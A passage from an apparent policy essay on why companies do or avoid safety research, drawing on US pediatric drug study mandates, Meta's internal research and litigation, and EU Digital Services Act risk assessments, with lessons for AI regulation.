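Still, the FDA had very little power to make companies finish required studies on time. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) followed 137 required studies of drugs approved from 2015 to 2019. Companies fell behind on 65 of them. The FDA could send a public letter of noncompliance only after a study's final deadline had passed, and it sent letters for nine studies. Companies later completed two of the nine, and the other seven were still late a median of four years after the letter.

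The act has never let the FDA withdraw a drug's approval over a missing study, and it also ruled out fines until a law of February 3, 2026 allowed penalties for companies that have shown a lack of "due diligence". *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026), by a lawyer who writes about drug regulation, explains this change and describes a possible way to avoid the requirement. Generic drugs are exempt, so a company could seek approval for a generic copy of its own product, give up the original approval and sell the copy under the brand name. Karst knows of no case in which this has happened.

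Karst mainly objects that the requirement applies regardless of cost. The studies can make a profitable drug effectively worthless, and the company must still do them or stop selling it. A company that finds the reward too small can decline to do the studies, so the reward can't drive a useful drug off the market.

### Childhood cancer and the RACE for Children Act

The requirement originally applied only to the disease named in the company's application. Suppose a lung cancer drug blocks a protein that also helps a nerve tumour grow in small children. Children don't get that lung cancer, so the FDA would have waived the study in children, even though the drug might have helped those with the nerve tumour. Drugs for rare diseases were also exempt. *Off‐label prescribing of targeted anticancer therapy at a large pediatric cancer center* cites a count in which only 17 of the 78 adult cancer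 drugs approved from 2007 to 2017 had information about children on their labels.

Congress passed the RACE for Children Act in 2017, and it took effect in August 2020. The Act requires a company to plan a study in children if its drug's molecular target matters to the growth of a childhood cancer, even if the disease the drug treats in adults is rare or never occurs in children.

The law clearly increased the number of requirements. According to Friends of Cancer Research's *Assessing the Impact of the Research to Accelerate Cures and Equity*, 14 drugs had a required study by the end of April 2024, 10 of them for rare diseases. The law's effect on the number of children's trials is less clear. *The RACE Act and Pediatric Trials of Adult Cancer Drugs* found that researchers had tested 26 of 40 drugs (65%) in children before the law and 12 of 21 (57%) after it, a difference that could easily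 be due to chance. The trials did start earlier, with the median start moving from about the time of approval to 2.8 years before it.

Part of that shift may appear only because recent drugs have had less time for later trials to start. A trial that starts four years after approval can be counted for a drug approved in 2018 but not yet for one approved in 2023, so recent drugs will seem to have mostly early trials. The same problem would make the share of recent drugs tested in children look too low. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* reports that approvals for childhood cancers have risen substantially, but attributes the rise to scientific advances as well as regulation.

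The FDA deferred all the required studies for the 14 drugs until after approval, so they may be less likely to be completed. In the European Union, *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* found that companies were 89% less likely to complete a required study if they had planned to finish it after the drug went on sale. The February 2026 law extends the requirement to some combinations of cancer drugs, but only for applications from 2029, according to Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck's *A Closer Look at FDA Policies Included in the Consolidated Appropriations Act*.

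### How far this applies to AI

The reward worked partly because the FDA helped define the research question. Companies could propose a study, but the FDA specified the disease, the number of trials and the number of children, and it made its requests stricter over time. AI companies that do safety research to please buyers have no such agency checking their study designs. A government that wanted to pay for research on catastrophic risks would need one. The government would also have to avoid tying the payment to sales, because a sales-based reward would give a company nothing for studying a model it uses only internally.

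The cancer gap arose because legislators tied the requirement to the disease in the application. That was a sensible category, but until 2020 the requirement did not cover drugs that fell outside it. A law that relies on named risks, as the EU's AI Act does through its Code of Practice, could leave out a hazard in the same way.

The analogy is weakest on approval. Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it, so the agency knows about every new drug and can attach a study requirement to its approval. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The FDA's experience also suggests that a regulator has much less influence after it grants approval. An AI regulator that can't withhold approval would depend on penalties from the beginning, and the FDA had to wait more than 20 years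 for fines.

Drug researchers also know roughly how to answer their question with a trial, but there is no equally accepted test for loss of control over AI. A drug study that is eight years late can still help children who take the drug, because a drug, unlike an AI model, stays the same for decades.

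## Social media companies under advertisers, courts and the EU

Social media companies can study their products much more easily than drug companies can. They can change a feature for a million users and compare them within days to a million users without the change, so what they measure depends mostly on what they want to know. Since 2017 the same few companies have faced pressure from advertisers, from American courts and leaks, and from a European law that requires them to study risks every year.

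### What advertisers wanted to know

Most people pay nothing to use YouTube or Instagram. Advertisers are the paying customers, so harm to a teenager who uses these apps is harm to a third party.

In early 2017 *The Times* of London reported that YouTube was showing well-known brands' adverts alongside extremist videos. The British government, *The Guardian* and then large American companies such as AT&T suspended their advertising. They wanted control over where their adverts appeared, which the industry calls "brand safety", and someone other than Google, YouTube's owner, to check the placements.

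Within weeks, YouTube gave advertisers more ways to avoid particular subjects, agreed to let outside firms check where adverts ran, and stopped placing adverts on channels with fewer than 10,000 views. In 2019 large advertisers founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media. It worked with the platforms on shared definitions of harmful content, such as hate speech and terrorism, and on a minimum standard for content that could carry adverts.

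YouTube also began to track its "violative view rate" in 2017, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. It estimates this rate by having people check a sample. The rate was 0.16–0.18% in the last quarter of 2020, more than 70% lower than three years earlier. Facebook published its first estimate for hate speech in November 2020, four months after more than 1,000 companies joined a boycott. It estimated that about 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. The boycotts probably encouraged this work, but governments were also pressing both companies to remove such material.

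Users benefit when a platform shows fewer extremist videos. But suppose a 14-year-old girl stays up until 2 a.m. every night watching videos about diets and exercise, none of which breaks a rule. Her violative view rate is zero, and every advert she sees is next to a video that is harmless on its own. If the videos harm her, the harm comes from their number and repetition, which checking videos one at a time can't detect. The platform also earns more from her because it can show her more adverts, and advertisers have no commercial reason to check whether she is losing sleep.

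Advertisers have limited power even on the issues that concern them. The 100 biggest brands accounted for only about 6% of Facebook's advertising revenue in 2019. The advertisers' alliance closed in August 2024, days after X sued it, alleging an illegal boycott.

### What Meta's own researchers found

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, studied harm to its users without any advertiser asking it to. Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, lists findings from unsealed court documents. In 2018 company researchers surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and classed 55% as mildly addicted to social media and 3.1% as severely addicted. In 2019 Facebook's researchers published the 3.1% as an upper limit on "problematic use", an estimate that left out the mildly addicted group. In 2022 an internal audit allegedly found that Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate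 adults to teenage users in a single day.

The public learned about some of this research in September 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* published documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. In one study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that the same research covered 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety. On 11 of them, more of the girls with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Meta also pointed out that some of the studies were very small. The two descriptions can both be accurate, but they don't show what Instagram caused, because the researchers asked girls for their own opinion of its effect.

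A 2020 experiment called Project Mercury gives better evidence. According to a court filing unsealed in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then cancelled further work and withheld the result. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. One weakness of the method was that participants knew they had left Facebook and may have felt better because they expected to.

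In September 2025 current and former employees told Congress that, after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since 2022, including youth safety. The next month a judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that Meta couldn't keep some of its lawyers' advice confidential, because the lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings to reduce the company's liability. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling is the most direct evidence that fear of lawsuits, and not just of bad publicity, affected the research.

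### The studies in court

For years, an American law known as Section 230 protected platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Plaintiffs avoided it by suing over the design of the apps and over Meta's statements about safety. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) explains that companies usually invoke Section 230 to end a case before they have to hand over internal documents. Once judges let the claims continue, Meta had to hand over its documents, and the New Mexico jury saw some of them.

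Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors imposed a $375 million penalty after finding that Meta had failed to protect minors from sexual predators and had misled the public about safety, according to Harvard Gazette (2026). In Los Angeles, jurors found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as endless scrolling and had failed to warn users. They awarded $6 million, and both companies have appealed, according to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*. In August the New Mexico judge added $567 million for a fund to repair the harm, though he wrote that Meta was "not alone" in contributing to the state's youth mental health crisis, according to Gil (2026) in *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*.

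That month four states also took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, accusing it of hiding research. One internal document described teenagers as "hooked" (The Irish Times, *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). Less than ten days after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on whether its competitors accept similar terms. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). In October Meta settled with a teenager during another trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

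Meta had already done the best-known studies that the plaintiffs used when the main wave of cases began, so the lawsuits didn't prompt that research. The settlement will lead to some new research, however. Meta must meet accuracy targets for telling children, teenagers and adults apart, and a new foundation will study teenagers' well-being online. An outside auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the audit reports will apparently be confidential.

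These cases concern addiction, mental health and sexual exploitation, for which lawyers can identify individual victims. They don't cover harm spread across a whole society, such as angrier politics.

### When it pays not to know

A company that studies a harm creates evidence that it knew about the harm. Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., said Meta called its products safe "when its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", according to News From The States. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* warns company lawyers that every internal debate over such features is now potential evidence.

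Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a profitable feature harms teenagers. A study would cost $5 million, and removing the feature would cost $200 million in lost advertising. If the feature is harmful, the company expects to pay $100 million in damages if it never studied the question, $400 million if it knew and did nothing, and nothing if it removed the feature. A company that cares only about money does the study if

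s + p · min(F, K) < p · I

where s is the cost of the study, p the chance of harm, F the cost of the fix, K the damages if it knew, and I the damages if it didn't. The left side is 5 + 0.5 · 200 = 105 and the right side is 0.5 · 100 = 50, so the company prefers not to know.

If the fix cost only $20 million, the left side would be 15 and the company would do the study. Liability therefore mainly discourages studies of features that would be costly for the company to lose, such as those that keep people scrolling.

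The main objection is that courts can also hold a company liable for harms it didn't know about. Negligence law asks what a careful company should have known, and strict product liability may apply regardless of what it knew. In the example, the company does the study if not knowing would cost it more than $210 million. Outsiders may also do the research. Economists led by Hunt Allcott paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and reported in 2020 that their well-being improved slightly. In New Mexico, the case against Meta was partly that it had misled the public, and a company can avoid that charge by publishing what it finds.

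This objection is strong for harms that outsiders can study, but weaker for something like the 1.4 million recommended adults. Only Instagram had that data, and a jury can't easily blame a company for missing a problem that nobody else knows exists. A company that has done no research can also truthfully say it has no evidence of harm. The law does penalise ignorance, but probably not enough to outweigh the advantage of having no damaging documents.

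### Protecting research or requiring it

One possible remedy is to stop plaintiffs from using a company's safety studies against it. American courts already apply a similar rule to repairs. If a shop fixes a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove negligence. Another remedy is to require companies to do the research.

| Rule | What the company does | Expected cost ($ million) |
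|---|---|---|
| No special rule | Doesn't study the feature | 50 |
| Courts can't use the study | Doesn't study the feature | 50 |
| Damages for ignorance rise to $300 million | Studies it and removes it if harmful | 105 |
| Compulsory study that courts can use | Studies it and removes it if harmful | 105 |
| Compulsory study that courts can't use | Studies it and keeps it even if harmful | 55 |

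Protecting studies from use in court achieves nothing by itself here, because the company would pay for a study and then keep the feature. Protection would help more at a company whose staff want to do the research but whose lawyers object. It would also have kept Meta's studies from the juries. The threat of higher damages discourages voluntary research, but once the research is compulsory, the same threat gives the company a reason to act on the results.

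Outside researchers need a different kind of protection, because a platform can close their accounts or sue them. Stanford HAI notes that voluntary promises and government guidelines protect people who look for security flaws in ordinary software, but that AI safety researchers have nothing comparable. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified in Oakland, wants someone other than Meta to measure the harm young people experience.

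As with manipulation tests under the AI Act, a compulsory study may also be superficial unless officials can recognise a good one.

### Yearly risk assessments in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act makes such research compulsory for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the risks that their design and use create, including illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' well-being. They must reduce those risks, pay for an outside audit and publish the results. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Approved researchers can apply for data that isn't public, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025.

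Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first reports in late 2024, more than a year after the earliest assessments. In *DSA risk assessment reports*, Albert (2024) notes early questions about the timing and the passages the companies had blacked out.

The table shows how five platforms dealt with excessive use. It draws on the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*.

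| Platform | What the company covered | What reviewers found missing |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The risk that its design makes children addicted, with reminders to take breaks | Whether the reminders work |
| Facebook | "Problematic use", a term that appears once in 95 pages | How its features might encourage such use |
| TikTok | A tool for limiting screen time | How its design contributes, and whether the tool works |
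| X | The risk that heavy use leads to depression or suicidal thoughts | Any measure against heavy use, since X cited only its ban on promoting suicide |
| Snapchat | Seven pages on well-being, mostly about content | The effects of disappearing messages and of suggesting adults to minors as contacts |

The European duty led TikTok to describe its screen-time tool, but the public learned of the company's evidence about the tool's effect from an American lawsuit. Internal documents from that case suggest that the tool barely changed how long teenagers spent on the app.

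The companies' risk ratings are also hard to interpret. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) found that Snapchat rated severity on three levels and Meta on five, while Google used no scale. Facebook rated child sexual abuse material at level 5 before its safeguards and level 2 after them, but nobody outside Meta can check that reduction without published figures on how many people still see such material. The Knight-Georgetown Institute concluded that the first round provided no new information about the platforms' risks or how well their safeguards work.

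Later risk assessments improved only a little. ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) found some progress by 2025, but also vague statements, unsupported claims, and less attention to fundamental rights than to other risks. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) found no substantive change in how the reports covered elections and public debate between the first published reports and those of November 2025. The companies still mostly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign propagandists, and rarely examined whether their own ranking of posts was part of the problem. All these reviewers want stricter rules, but their criticisms are specific and agree closely.

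The law made companies write about subjects that advertisers and plaintiffs had mostly ignored, such as election interference and freedom of expression. It has been much less successful at making them measure anything, partly because officials didn't tell them what to measure. The first yearly overview by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, listed the companies' safeguards without judging whether they worked. The board plans to say more in later editions as outside researchers get data, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*.

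Enforcement may improve the assessments. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok hadn't properly assessed how features such as endless scrolling could harm its users. TikTok strongly disputed this. The AI Act's Code of Practice has stricter rules for testing, but it also has companies describe their own risks.

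### Signs of the same caution at AI companies

AI companies have at least as much reason as Meta to worry about their internal documents. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that legal experts think Section 230 won't protect a chatbot's developer, because the chatbot writes its own answers. Olson expects records of internal warnings and tests to influence judges and juries in AI cases. The families suing OpenAI over suicides will want to see such records.

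There is some evidence that OpenAI has become more careful about what it publishes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that communications staff had growing influence. In late 2025, four people told *WIRED* that the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI said it had only widened the economic research team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

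Neither account gives lawsuits as the reason. Workers who lose their jobs to AI can hardly sue the developer, so concern about public opinion and future laws explains the economic case better. OpenAI also published its estimate of how many users may be too attached to ChatGPT, despite the legal risk.

In 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, study how people use its models by analysing about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers never saw the raw transcripts, and the sample left out business customers (Captain Compliance, *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*). This is more access than Meta's critics usually had, but Anthropic offered it voluntarily and could withdraw it.

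There is no public evidence that an AI company has stopped a safety study because its lawyers feared a lawsuit. Legal advice to stop a study would normally be confidential. The advice at Meta became public only because a judge ordered the company to hand it over, four years after Haugen's disclosures.
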